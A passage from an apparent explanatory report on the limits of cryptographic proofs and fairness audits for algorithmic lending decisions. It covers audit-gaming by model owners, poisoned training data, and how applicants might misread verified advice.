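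| The lender repeats the random draw | Detects it if the applicant contributes to the draw | Detects it only as a pattern across many cases | Does not detect it |
| The rule disadvantages a group | Detects it only if the lender has to prove a specific fairness property | Can detect it by comparing groups | Rarely detects it from one case |

### What a valid proof leaves open

A lender can follow its announced rule even when the rule is unfair. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving that software matches its specification does not make the specification lawful or good policy. They suggest also proving specific properties, such as that an applicant's score would be the same if her gender were different. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes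 rather than the code. A rule that ignores gender can still rely on employment history shaped by discrimination.

Even a proved fairness score can mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows that a model owner who knows some of the audit data can choose training data that make the model look almost perfectly fair in the audit and extremely unfair in use. In Liang and colleagues' procedure, the model is sealed before the auditor picks the test data, which removes this opportunity. The auditor still has to pick data that represent the people the model will judge.

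Proofs about a model's outputs do not show that its training data were reliable either. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) states that the system's proofs do not address training or poisoned data. A proof of training would show which sealed data the lender used, but if those data recorded repaid loans as defaults, the proof would still be valid even though the model had learned the errors.

Most applicants will never check a proof themselves. Canetti and colleagues compare this with the lock icon in a web browser, which people trust because a reputable company wrote the software and independent experts audited it. An applicant might trust a similar icon on a loan website, but she would still have to interpret the advice herself. Many receivers in the urn game misjudged messages even when they could see the binding policy, and an applicant could likewise mistake a verified recommendation to pay for a promise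 of a loan.
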